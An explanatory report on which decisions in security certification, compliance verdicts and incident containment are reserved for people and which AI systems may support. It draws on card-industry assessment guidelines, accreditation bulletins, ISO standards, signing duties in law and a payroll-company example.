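# Limits on AI decisions about security certification, compliance status and changes to a client's security

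## What is decided when security is judged or changed

A company that hands its payroll or customer records to a supplier can rarely inspect the supplier's computers, so it relies on a statement that the supplier's systems meet a published security standard. The best-known such statement is a certificate from an independent body. Many companies also pay an outside firm to monitor their systems and change their defences when an attack starts. AI systems now take part in both kinds of work. They collect evidence and draft judgements on it, and some products can close an account or disconnect a computer from the network without human action. Standards bodies, laws and firms reserve some of these steps for people.

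The client is the organisation whose security someone else assesses, certifies or manages. The assessor, such as an auditor, is the person or firm that examines evidence and judges whether the client meets a security requirement. A requirement is one rule in a security standard, such as removing a person's access when they leave the organisation. A control is a measure the client uses to meet a requirement.

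### Three decisions about a payroll company

Larkfield, an invented client, sells payroll software to 900 small employers. It stores their employees' salaries and bank details and sends the payment files to the banks on the 28th of each month.

An assessor checking the rule about leavers makes the first decision. Larkfield's control is a link between its personnel and login systems that closes each account on the holder's last day. The assessor asks for the names of everyone who left in the past year, including contractors, and compares each leaving date with the date the account closed. The dates match for 22 of the 23 names. One contractor's account stayed open for nine days because the personnel system does not list contractors and a manager forgot. The assessor can treat this as a single lapse and mark the requirement as met, or conclude that the control never covered contractors and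 mark the requirement as not met. Her judgement on one requirement (met, not met or not applicable) is a finding. Larkfield's managers rely on it, since they will probably stop worrying about a control that has passed. A wrong "met" leaves former contractors with a way into salary data, and a wrong "not met" leads to a repair Larkfield did not need and perhaps some weeks of delay. Either error is fairly easy to correct while the file is open, because anyone can pull the logs again.

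Some weeks later a certification body, an independent firm that issues certificates, reviews the whole file and decides that Larkfield meets the standard. The 900 employers, their auditors and perhaps an insurer rely on the certificate, and none of them will see the list of leavers. A mistake now spreads, because each employer enters the certificate in its supplier records and asks nothing further. If the certification body wrongly refuses the certificate, Larkfield can lose its contracts. The body can suspend or withdraw a certificate it should not have issued, but by then customers may have moved their data.

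The third decision belongs to Larkfield's security provider, the outside firm that monitors its systems. At ten past two in the morning on the 28th, the account that submits the payment files logs in from a country where Larkfield has no staff, and the provider disables it. This is containment, an action that limits an attack. If Larkfield has approved such a step in advance for stated conditions, it is also a pre-authorised action; otherwise the provider has to wake someone at Larkfield for approval. Larkfield and the employees who expect their pay both rely on the provider's judgement. If a thief is using the account, waiting could let the thief redirect a month of salaries. If the login came from a Larkfield engineer fixing the payment run on holiday, disabling the account leaves thousands of people without pay that morning. The provider can restore the account in a minute, but it cannot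 undo the missed payday. Disabling the account gives customers no statement to read, but it changes Larkfield's security posture, meaning the state of its defences at a given time: settings, access rights, patches, monitoring and known gaps.

### From a requirement to a customer's reliance

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, divides certification into separate steps. Someone selects material to examine, and someone tests or audits it to determine how far the client fulfils the requirements. A reviewer then considers whether the selection and the examination were adequate. The decision follows, which the vocabulary defines as a conclusion that fulfilment "has or has not been demonstrated", and then a statement is issued.

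At Larkfield, the assessor checks the evidence (the names and the login records) against the requirement about leavers and makes a finding. The findings on all the requirements are combined into a compliance verdict, the overall judgement of whether a client meets a standard. Some schemes need every applicable requirement to be met, while others allow a certificate despite minor gaps if the client has a plan to close them. The employers rely on the certificate, which is based on the verdict.

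A verdict is a claim about what somebody has demonstrated, and only indirectly a claim about safety. Larkfield could close every account on time and still fail because it kept no records, or it could pass because nobody asked about contractors.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary already allows for automation early in the process. Its note on sampling lists an automated system, alongside professional judgement, as a basis for selecting material. Under its definition of inspection, an inspector determines conformity with detailed requirements directly, but with general requirements "on the basis of professional judgement". A minimum password length is a detailed requirement, while a rule that each person's access must suit their job is a general one, and two competent assessors might disagree about whether it has been met.

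Sound evidence can still lead to a bad finding. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a guide to one common type of security report, gives the example of a tool that correctly reports that encryption is "enabled" on the databases it monitors. An assessor also needs to know whether the tool monitors every database that matters. Evidence from a single moment can mislead too. One security alert on a screen shows that the alerting system works, but not whether staff dealt with such alerts all year. A protective setting on a software repository may be on today but have been off in March. KPMG sells audits and has a reason to stress what auditors add, but the examples don't depend on its authority. Better software could prevent some of these errors, for instance by keeping a history of every setting.

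Customers at the end of the chain have less information to rely on. According to the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, and every statement has a scope. Larkfield's certificate might cover the payroll application but not the support desk, whose staff can open the same records.

### Who makes the statement

In a self-assessment, the client judges itself. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the client and under its control still performs a first-party activity, and the resulting statement is a declaration. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a client meets a standard.

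The word "attestation" can confuse readers because it has two meanings. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it means issuing any statement that something has been shown to meet requirements, so declarations and certificates are both attestations. US accountants use it for a licensed accountant's signed opinion on a client's controls, and this narrower meaning is the usual one in security.

Accreditation is official recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. It does not cover the body's clients. Accreditation is not compulsory, as ISO explains in its advice to buyers, and a body without it may still be reputable.

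Authorisation is a decision to take a risk. A responsible official lets a system operate and accepts the remaining risk, so the official can reject a certified service or accept one with known faults. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services, called its certification an "authorization" until 2026, when it changed the name to avoid confusion with an agency's authorisation to operate. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), an agency that uses a certified service must still complete its own authorisation.

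Most of the examples in this field come from five standards and schemes. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets requirements for organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data. A merchant either completes a self-assessment questionnaire or brings in a qualified assessor, depending mainly on how many card payments it handles.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, meaning the policies, risk assessments and controls an organisation uses to manage its security. ISO and IEC publish the standard jointly, but independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates.

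SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is an examination of a service company's controls that ends in a report with an accountant's opinion. Only an independent, licensed accounting firm can issue that report, as Wisnieski (2026) stresses in *SOC 2 Isn’t A Software Feature, It’s An Independent Attestation*, written on behalf of a firm that does such work.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, gives US agencies a standard, reusable assessment of cloud services that process unclassified information. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x, a newer path built on more measurable and reusable evidence, had left its pilot stage. It also announced that the programme's new rules would be mandatory for everyone from January 2027.

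The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Defense Department's programme for checking that contractors protect sensitive government information. It has three levels. The department planned to move many contractors from self-assessment to outside assessment in November 2026.

The department suspended that move in July 2026 because of the cost to contractors. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* reports that the suspension changed how contractors are to show compliance but left their security obligations as they were. Most of these firms therefore now use a weaker kind of statement to show that they meet the same requirements. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a company of five people received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any necessary fixes. Because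 the quote combines the cost of judging the company's security with the cost of fixing it, it cannot show how much money automated judgement would save.

Customers do not seem to have fully followed the department. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, in which 23.3% of the large contractors that hire others said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, and another 39.5% had not decided. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said their customers had paused it, but 76.6% had heard nothing, which is poor evidence that their customers still want a certificate. Redspin also benefits if customers keep asking for certificates. The survey supports only the conclusion that some buyers value an independent judgement enough to keep asking for it after the government has stopped.

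### Gathering, recommending, deciding and carrying out

An AI system could take part at any point in these processes, so whether "AI does the audit" is too broad a question to answer. A widely used way to divide it comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages at which a machine can replace human work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

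The scale for the decision stage has ten levels. At level one the computer offers no help. At level four it suggests one option, at level five it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level seven up it acts by itself, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards.

An AI system's work in security can usefully be divided into four roles: gathering information, recommending, deciding and carrying out decisions. These roles match the four stages only roughly. Analysis feeds a recommendation, but recommending and deciding both belong to the third stage, at different levels. If a person weighs the output before deciding, the system provides decision support. If the output takes effect without a person's judgement on that case, the decision is autonomous. Level six can be either. For example,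 if the provider's software gives an analyst two minutes to object but the analyst is looking at another screen, the decision is autonomous.

Two products that Larkfield might use show how uneven automation can be within one product.

| Stage | Platform that prepares a SOC 2 examination | Provider's tool for suspicious logins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Automatic: copies settings and account lists from cloud services | Automatic: collects every login |
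| Analysing it | Mostly automatic: compares leaving dates with account closures | Automatic: scores the login as suspicious |
| Deciding | Manual: the accountant judges the late closure | Set by the contract: an analyst approves, or a pre-authorised rule applies |
| Carrying out | Manual: the accounting firm signs and issues the report | Automatic: disables the account |

A vendor could fairly describe either product as highly automated. The platform has almost no automation in its last two stages, while the login tool may leave a person in charge of only the third stage.

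The stages also affect one another, which the table does not show. If the platform takes its list of leavers from Larkfield's personnel system, it never collects the contractor's name. The accountant then sees no discrepancy and marks the requirement as met, so a gap in the automatic gathering of information determines a manual decision. A draft finding that reads "met" can have a similar effect through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

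EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, which notes the later criticism that levels of automation "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". An analyst's one-click approval of the tool's suggestion puts Larkfield's missed payday at level five, but that level does not settle whether the analyst, the provider or Larkfield itself is responsible for the unpaid salaries.

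## Which steps of an assessment are reserved to people

The most explicit rules on AI in security assessments come from the payment card industry. PCI SSC's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) contains guidelines for the assessors who judge clients against PCI DSS and related standards. PCI SSC, the PCI Security Standards Council, maintains those standards. It regards AI as a tool that cannot take an assessor's place, and it gives four examples of work that AI should not do:

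- make the final judgement on any individual requirement or on the report as a whole
- interpret complex requirements or assess issues that depend on context
- authorise the release of findings or reports
- perform inspections or on-site evaluations

If a client uses AI to monitor its compliance, the assessor cannot rely on that system's assessment of the evidence. She has to draw samples, examine records and interview staff independently.

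These are guidelines, and the list of four uses "should". Elsewhere the Council is firmer, saying that AI "cannot assume the role of an assessor" and requiring assessors to verify AI findings through human oversight and quality checks. The "should" in the list probably gives assessors little extra discretion. The Council holds the lead assessor and her firm responsible for the outcome and warns that they can expect to bear the consequences if an AI system's output is poor.

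Malone (2025) announced the guidelines for the Council in *New Guidance* on 17 March 2025. They are still at Version 1.0. The Council published another document on AI in autumn 2026, but on a different subject. Malone, in *Just Published*, says it covers the security of AI in payment environments and the defence of ordinary systems against attackers who use AI.

### An assessment under the card guidelines

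Suppose Larkfield, the payroll company, collects its fees by card and hires a qualified assessor. The table applies the Council's guidelines to nine steps of her work.

| Step | What AI may do | What a person has to do | How explicit the guidelines are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Propose which systems to include | Settle which systems the assessment covers | No rule; inferred from the limit on issues that depend on context |
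| Document review | Search policies, diagrams, code, settings and logs for gaps | Test the tool and verify its results | Explicit |
| Sampling | Compare records and flag missing items | Sample independently of the client's AI | Explicit only about the client's AI |
| Interviews | Schedule, transcribe and summarise | Question staff; confirm the transcript with them | Explicit about AI's support role |
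| Findings | Offer a preliminary analysis | Judge each requirement | Explicit |
| Draft report | Suggest wording, including on compliance status | Compare the draft with the evidence and approve it | Explicit |
| Quality review | Nothing listed | Check the AI output, and separately check the report | Explicit about people's duties only |
| Decision | Nothing listed | Give the compliance verdict | Explicit |
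| Release | Nothing listed | Authorise the release | Explicit |

Scope is the least settled of these steps. The boundary of a card system depends on details that may not appear in any document. Larkfield's support desk might use an AI assistant that sees only tokens, which are stand-ins for customers' card numbers. Help Net Security's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026) reports that the Council's newer document treats access to both tokens and a tool that turns them back into card numbers as access to readable data. Software can apply that rule once someone knows which tools the assistant can use, but finding out may require talking to the engineer who set it up. A wrong answer is also hard to catch later, because the assessor gets no evidence from a system left out of scope.

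AI has the most freedom in document review. The Council accepts that some systems can search thousands of log entries and find problems that might take an assessor days to uncover. AI may check revision dates and report whether required items are present.

For a simple requirement, that last permission comes close to a finding. If the rule is a minimum password length of twelve characters and the software has read every relevant setting, little seems left to judge. The Council's limit on interpretation mentions only complex requirements, so AI may apparently interpret this one. A person must still mark it as met, because the limit on final judgements covers every requirement. That person can check whether the software did read every relevant setting. It could miss some, just as the tool in KPMG's example correctly reports encryption on the databases it monitors but misses the others.

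The Council wants assessors' firms to test each AI system against known benchmarks, run a pilot before full use, and apply the system only to types of evidence for which they have tested and approved it. The Council does not endorse or qualify any product itself, so two firms could both follow the guidelines and rely on tools of quite different accuracy.

### Sampling and the client's own AI

*Revolutionizing PCI DSS Assessments*, a slide deck that the software vendor Fieldguide presented at a meeting of the Council's community, shows how AI might help with sampling. The software compares the client's data with a predefined sample list, flags items that are missing, duplicated or inconsistent, and gives the assessor a cleaned sample. The slides contain no error rates, but this division of labour fits the guidelines because the assessor still does the testing.

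The rule about the client's AI is stricter and more open to dispute. If Larkfield runs a compliance monitor that checks every leaver's account each night and reports that all of them closed on time, the assessor may not record this result in her file. Instead, she picks perhaps eight leavers and checks their accounts herself. Larkfield's managers could reasonably object that she has replaced a complete check with a partial one. Auditors began sampling because people cannot examine everything, but the monitor is able to check every account.

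However, if the monitor took its names from the personnel system, it would miss the contractor every night. An assessor who draws her eight names from the list of building passes might find him. Most of her sample's value comes from using a different list from the monitor's.

The guidelines also allow a better arrangement than either side suggests. The Council forbids the assessor to rely on the client's AI to assess evidence, but lets her use her own AI to review large volumes of logs and settings. She can therefore run her own check on all the leavers and add a sample from an independent source. The guidelines have no rule against Larkfield and the assessor using the same vendor's software. If they did, her check would be formally independent but might miss the same problems as the monitor.

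### Interviews and site visits

The Council lets AI schedule remote interviews, transcribe them, summarise the main points and highlight requirements that the assessor may need to revisit. Assessors should record that they used AI and confirm the transcript and the summary with everyone who took part. This confirmation matters because a summary can omit an important qualification. If Larkfield's personnel manager says "we usually tell IT about contractors" and the summary reads "IT is told about contractors", the assessor could miss that IT isn't always told.

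It is less clear whether an AI system may ask the interview questions itself. The four examples of forbidden work do not include this, but the Council describes AI as facilitating interviews, and it requires assessors to conduct interviews when a client uses AI to monitor its own compliance. An assessor who had a chatbot question Larkfield's staff and read only the transcript would have weak grounds for saying that she conducted the interview.

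The card guidelines are clear about the limit on site visits, but certification of management systems leaves more room for technology. *Use of AI in third-party certification processes* (Rosam, 2024) cites a document from the International Accreditation Forum, the association of accreditation bodies, that lists AI, drones, video cameras and wearable devices as technology an auditor may use on site or remotely. Allowing an auditor to use a tool during a visit does not allow the tool to replace the auditor, so the two texts conflict less than they first appear to.

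Rosam also reports that a UKAS-accredited certification body used AI for evidence collection, risk analysis and reporting, and closed after demonstrating the method. Rosam is the product chief of a company that develops AI for audits, and he gives no error rates. His account shows that AI can have a place in accredited work, but not how good the resulting audits were.

Before using any of these tools on Larkfield's data, the assessor should tell the company what the AI will do and obtain its consent. The assessor should also assure the company that a human assessor will review and approve all AI output. This is a large promise if the software summarizes each of several hundred documents, and the client can later ask who reviewed the summaries.

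### From findings to release

The work papers, which come between the evidence and the report, record what the assessor examined and concluded. AI may organise and summarise them and suggest where to look further. The Council expects every output to be validated by a person with qualifications suited to its content. If AI draws a diagram of Larkfield's network, for example, a network engineer should check it, because the lead assessor may understand PCI DSS very well and still fail to notice a missing connection between two servers.

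In the draft report, AI may suggest wording for the executive summary, the recommendations and even the client's compliance status. The software may draft the sentence stating that Larkfield meets a requirement, but the lead assessor must check it against the assessment results and approve it.

The quality review then has two parts, which the Council warns firms not to confuse. The first tests the AI system's output and includes regular checks for bias. The person who validates its accuracy should not have coded or developed the tool. The second tests whether the report is accurate and complete. A report can pass the second check and still contain an AI error. For example, if the draft lists all 22 leavers as having lost access on time, and the work papers contain the same 22 names, the report matches its file, but both omit the contractor.

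Release is a separate step because other people begin to rely on the report at that point. The guidelines forbid AI to authorise the release, but software can email the report after the lead assessor has approved it. A workflow that sends the report as soon as every field is complete would let the software decide that the assessment was finished.

The Council is more permissive about AI that acts on a client's systems. Help Net Security reports that the Council's newer document describes two arrangements, one in which a person approves each task and another in which the AI performs authorised actions under monitoring without approval for each one. Where an AI agent can see readable card numbers, the Council recommends explicit human approval for any action involving them. All of this guidance is advisory. Under the monitored arrangement, an agent could change a setting on one of Larkfield's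 payment servers without approval for that change, but no AI system could record that the server meets the requirement on settings.

That combination looks backwards, since a bad change can stop payments within seconds and a bad finding cannot. It is partly explained by the fact that a bad change is easier to notice and reverse. The Council wants clients who choose monitored autonomy to define what the system may do, what triggers a shutdown and how to reverse its changes. Larkfield can watch its own server and undo a mistake. The banks and card companies that rely on a finding cannot see the evidence behind it and have no comparable way to undo a mistake.

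### Accredited certification

If Larkfield also seeks an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, different rules apply. The body that issues the certificate answers to a national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or its German counterpart, DAkkS. Neither has published a list of forbidden tasks like the card council's.

UKAS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025), a bulletin of June 2025, contains no ban at all. UKAS tells certification bodies to notify it when they adopt AI, and it expects them to do the following:

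- validate each system before use and again after any change that affects the original validation
- manage the risk that staff rely on it too much
- publish how they use it and how they verified its output
- withdraw it from service if its results become questionable, and examine the effect on earlier assessments

The last item could be expensive, because a certification body that finds a fault in its document reader may have to reopen assessments it finished months ago, tell the clients and recall the work.

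A note in the 2025 UKAS bulletin lists human oversight as one of several ways to reduce over-reliance on AI, alongside regular audits and staff training. It refers to a "human-in-the-loop" mechanism, meaning that a person takes part while the system runs. People have the clearest role in handling complaints. If Larkfield complains that an AI output was wrong, people not previously involved in the matter should make or approve the decision.

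Nine months later the position was firmer. UKAS and DAkkS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) states that final decisions on conformity "must not be delegated to an AI system under current accreditation frameworks". It defines those decisions as the review and decision functions in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, so the ban covers two steps. At Larkfield, a person has to consider whether the auditors chose and examined enough material, and a person has to decide on the certificate.

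The rest of the joint bulletin describes a method, with three dimensions, for working out which existing rules apply to a given AI system.

The first consideration is the type of system, including its task, training data and technique. A fixed set of rules is generally easier to explain than a neural network, so a neural network may need extra measures before a certification body can account for its results. A system that keeps learning while in use may need continuous validation because it changes after it is tested.

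The requirements for an AI system also depend on where it is used in the process. UKAS and DAkkS give translation as an example. AI that translates a routine internal email does administrative work and is subject to few requirements beyond confidentiality. If the same software translates a technical document that the auditors will use as evidence, it becomes part of the assessment. For Larkfield, a mistranslated "should" in an access policy could change a finding.

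The remaining dimension is the degree of reliance, which UKAS and DAkkS divide into administrative support, advice or decision support, and "any attempt to delegate decisions to AI". Advisory systems require competent staff and validation, and if they affect essential steps, the certification body also needs processes that take account of automation bias. Certification bodies must report the degree of reliance when they notify the accreditation body. The top category for notification in UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) is "any level of automated decision-making", which might include small choices such as which log entries to read first. UKAS plans to add case studies to the joint bulletin over the coming year, and these may show how to distinguish such choices from decisions reserved to people.

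### How far the ban reaches

UKAS and DAkkS present their joint bulletin as informative. It creates no new requirements, and the accreditation standards remain authoritative, so the bulletin's ban on giving final decisions to AI can be only as strong as those standards. UKAS and DAkkS explain that where a standard explicitly gives a certification decision to a competent person, a certification body cannot substitute an autonomous system, however good the system is. That reasoning is sound, but it covers only standards that specify a person. The general ban would have less support under a standard that did not.

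ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems, does specify people for certificates such as ISO/IEC 27001. It requires the people who make the certification decision to be different from those who carried out the audit. The auditor who spent a week at Larkfield, and may have come to like its staff, therefore cannot also grant the certificate.

The rule's wording calls for people, so software does not satisfy it, even if software might serve the rule's purpose better. That purpose is to secure a fresh judgement, and someone in favour of automation could argue with some force that software is more likely to provide one than the auditor's colleague, because it has not met Larkfield's staff and has no friendship with the auditor to protect.

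AI can also weaken the independence between the auditor and the decision-maker. Suppose the auditor uses an AI system to analyse Larkfield's records, and the decision-maker uses the same system to summarise the auditor's file. If the system tends to overlook accounts that are missing from the personnel list, both people receive the same incomplete picture. The certification body has still involved two different people, as the standard requires, but it has lost some of the independence this was meant to provide. Giving the decision-maker direct access to the original evidence would help, although he would need time to read it.

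The phrase "under current accreditation frameworks" suggests that UKAS and DAkkS expect the frameworks to change. Some draft standards already allow for more automation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) describes a draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, the standard on certification schemes, that covers assessment activities performed exclusively by automated tools. The draft traces responsibility for these activities to people and organisations by treating whoever designs, deploys or operates such a tool as indirectly performing the assessment. A draft of the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, treats AI as equipment whose suitability an inspection body must establish. According to Anastasopoulos, neither draft gives AI a final decision.

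### Certification of persons

ISO/IEC 17024, the standard with the most developed text on AI, does not apply to Larkfield's certificate because it covers bodies that certify individuals, for instance by examining whether someone is competent in a profession. Melconian (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, reports that ISO published the new edition on 31 March 2026, that it is the first standard in its family to address AI directly, and that it neither prohibits nor endorses AI.

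Clause 6.5 contains the main rules. Anastasopoulos, who summarised its six points from the final draft, reports that competent staff must validate, monitor and oversee AI outputs. The certification body stays responsible, and must also manage bias and tell candidates when they interact with AI. He writes that human authority must "remain decisive" over processes that AI supports, but he is describing the clause's purpose, so the phrase may be stronger than the requirement itself.

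The new edition will take time to affect practice. ANAB, a US accreditation body, plans to assess certification bodies against it from October 2027, with a final transition deadline of 31 March 2029. ANAB draws attention to the use of AI in designing schemes, scoring candidates, supervising remote exams and handling complaints. Melconian expects ANAB's assessors to look for records of who reviewed which AI output and with what authority. His firm integrates AI systems for certification bodies, so it stands to gain if they prepare early.

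Clause 6.5 is at most a model for the certification of organisations. Anastasopoulos regards it as a model for the whole family of standards. It fits imperfectly because an exam candidate faces the AI in person and can complain about a score, while the employers who rely on Larkfield's certificate never see the system that read its logs. Disclosure to the candidate protects the person most affected. The equivalent for a security certificate would be disclosure to customers. UKAS's 2025 bulletin comes close to this by asking certification bodies to publish how they use AI.

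### The accountant's opinion

Wisnieski stresses the licensing rule that only an accounting firm can take the last step of a SOC 2 assessment, issuing the report. A company that sells Larkfield a compliance platform cannot issue it, even if its software collected every record and drafted every page.

The licensing rule determines who gives the SOC 2 opinion, not how the accountant reaches it. The card council's guidelines apply to each requirement, so an assessor who let AI judge individual requirements would depart from them even if the assessor personally decided the overall verdict. Checking compliance with the licensing rule alone would not reveal the same shortcut in a SOC 2 examination, because the licensed firm would still sign the opinion. Professional duties of care cover that gap, but they govern the quality of the work and don't list tasks forbidden to machines.

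### A draft finding accepted unchanged

All these rules depend on a distinction between a machine's suggestion and a person's judgement, which is hardest to apply when the two are identical. Suppose the assessor's software reads Larkfield's personnel and login records, finds that all 22 listed leavers lost access on time, and drafts a finding of "met" with two sentences of reasons. The assessor then approves the draft unchanged.

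The lack of changes does not show whether the assessor reviewed the draft properly. A good draft should need no changes, and an assessor required to edit every finding could make a trivial edit to each. The test is what she did before she approved it. If she approved sixty such drafts in ten minutes, no person judged the leavers requirement, and the AI made the finding autonomously, which it should not do under the card guidelines.

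If the assessor opened the records, compared them with the draft and understood why the software reached its result, she did roughly what the Council asks. It wants assessors to check AI content against the raw assessment data, and it wants AI systems to leave a traceable path so that nobody accepts an output without understanding the reasons for it. Her finding is permissible but wrong, or at least incomplete, because the contractor appears in neither the draft nor the personnel records she compared it with.

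A third assessor asks the personnel manager who else had a login last year. She finds the contractor and reconsiders the finding, though she may treat him as a single lapse and still mark the requirement as met. Only she has tested the draft against something the software had not read. Checking an AI output against the data that produced it can catch a misreading, but will rarely catch a gap in the data. The independent sampling and interviews that the Council requires when a client uses its own AI would therefore be just as useful when the assessor uses hers.

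The guidelines are less precise about software that drafts findings than about other cases. In the passage on reports, the Council has assessors compare AI-generated text with the findings, which assumes that someone has already made them. If the software also drafts the finding, assessors have no separate finding to compare the text with. The Council also asks firms to cross-check AI results against manual assessments, but does not state how often. A firm that repeated every assessment by hand would save almost no time by using AI, but one that repeated only one in fifty would rely on review alone for the other forty-nine.

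A reasonable objection to this concern is that it seems arbitrary to count reading a competent draft and agreeing with it as judgement when a person wrote the draft, but not when software did. Senior auditors have always signed work that juniors drafted, often without changing much, and nobody concludes that the junior made the decision. A certification decision-maker also accepts most of the audit team's findings without repeating the tests.

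A senior can read and agree with an AI system's draft as she would a junior's, but she may know more about the junior. She may have trained him, and she can ask him why he ignored the contractors and may learn that he never thought of them. He is also answerable for careless work, while the Council points out that a tool "cannot be held responsible". However, an AI system may record its reasons more fully than a tired junior does, and a firm that has tested it for a year may know its error rate better than the junior's. The firm needs that evidence before it trusts the system's drafts as much as a junior's.

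TIC Council (2026), the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, distinguishes human oversight from human accountability. Oversight means that qualified professionals monitor, validate and if necessary intervene, while accountability means that responsibility is assigned to an identified person or organisation. All three of Larkfield's assessors are accountable in this sense, but the one who approved sixty drafts in ten minutes exercised no oversight. A rule that only requires a named person to take responsibility would treat the three alike. So would the ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, because each approval counts as level five.

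The finished report would not show the difference, since the first two assessors would submit identical text. A quality reviewer would need work papers showing which records the assessor opened, whom she questioned and what she would have concluded without the draft. The Council expects firms to document how they validate AI output in general, but the guidelines do not require such a record for each finding. Without one, a firm cannot show that the person who approved the finding about Larkfield's leavers also made it.

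## Legal responsibility for a signed statement about security

The card council holds the assessor who approved sixty draft findings in ten minutes fully responsible for them. Most laws on security statements similarly tie the statement to a person or company that a court or regulator can take action against. A common argument for keeping these decisions with people is that nobody can sue or dismiss a piece of software, so a person has to decide. The strength of that argument depends on what the laws require of the person who signs.

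### Who has to sign

The strictest rule covers US government systems. In *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), known as SP 800-37, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how an agency authorises a system. A senior "authorizing official" reads the evidence, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs the decision. Nobody else in the agency can accept that risk, and only government personnel can hold the role. The official may delegate nearly all of the preparation, but not the decision or the signature. If an agency hired Larkfield to run its payroll, a contractor's software could test every control, but an agency official would still have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

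New Zealand separates the certificate from the acceptance of risk in much the same way. Under GCSB's *Conducting Certifications* (2025), part of the government's information security manual, an agency's chief information security officer normally grants the certificate after an audit. By granting it, the officer acknowledges that the controls are appropriate, properly implemented and effective. The certificate does not imply that the remaining risk is acceptable or that anyone has approved the system for operation. This distinction matters for AI because a machine might in principle establish the facts a certificate covers, but accepting a risk is a choice that somebody makes on an organisation's behalf.

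CMMC, the US programme for defence contractors, requires a senior company representative, the affirming official, to affirm in a government database that the company has implemented the security requirements that apply to it and will maintain them. The official repeats this every year, even if the company has passed an outside assessment. Canada is introducing a similar combination for its defence suppliers. MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026) describes a middle level with an external assessment of 98 controls and an annual affirmation. The affirmation makes someone responsible for the rest of the year, outside the few weeks when an assessor sees the company.

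Section 500.17(b) of New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, requires banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's financial regulator to report on their compliance by 15 April each year. A firm must either certify that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not and identify the sections it failed to meet. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign. They need data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance, but the regulation does not require a person to have gathered or analysed them. A chief executive could not check thousands of accounts herself, so in practice she relies on a process she trusts when she signs.

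The EU places the duty on boards and does not require a yearly signature. Article 20 of NIS2, the EU directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires management bodies to approve their organisation's security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. National law must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for infringements. Article 5 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, gives the management body ultimate responsibility for managing the firm's technology risk. A bank that buys payroll services from Larkfield remains fully responsible for its own duties under DORA, so it cannot pass them to Larkfield or to the body that certified Larkfield.

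All these laws require people to sign, approve or oversee, but none requires a person to judge whether each security requirement is met. An affirming official could sign a statement based on 110 findings that software made alone, if she were willing to take responsibility for them.

### A perfect score at LOGZONE

In the United States, the False Claims Act can apply to a false statement about security. It lets the government recover up to three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly claims public money on false grounds. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can be liable even if it avoided checking whether its statement was true. Private individuals, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

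LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, had two Navy contracts that required it to implement NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. It also had to post a score for its own compliance. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts some for each requirement it has not met, with larger deductions for more serious ones, down to a minimum of −203. According to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026), LOGZONE gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, but government assessors scored it at −170 in February 2024.

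The Justice Department announced the settlement on 18 June 2026 in *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. The government alleged that LOGZONE had knowingly submitted false claims for payment while failing to implement required controls between May 2021 and March 2025. LOGZONE had received about $682,000 under the two contracts, according to Crowell & Moring, and half of the settlement was restitution. The settlement includes no admission of liability, as DefenseScoop (2026) notes, and no court ruled on the allegations.

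LOGZONE's invoices probably mattered more than its score. The government alleged that the company asked for payment while knowing it was breaking the contracts' security terms. The company presumably also had the government's score from February 2024, so its invoices after that would have been the hardest to defend.

The government does not have to show that an attacker got in. *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* (National Law Review, 2026) makes this point about another case and reports that the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025.

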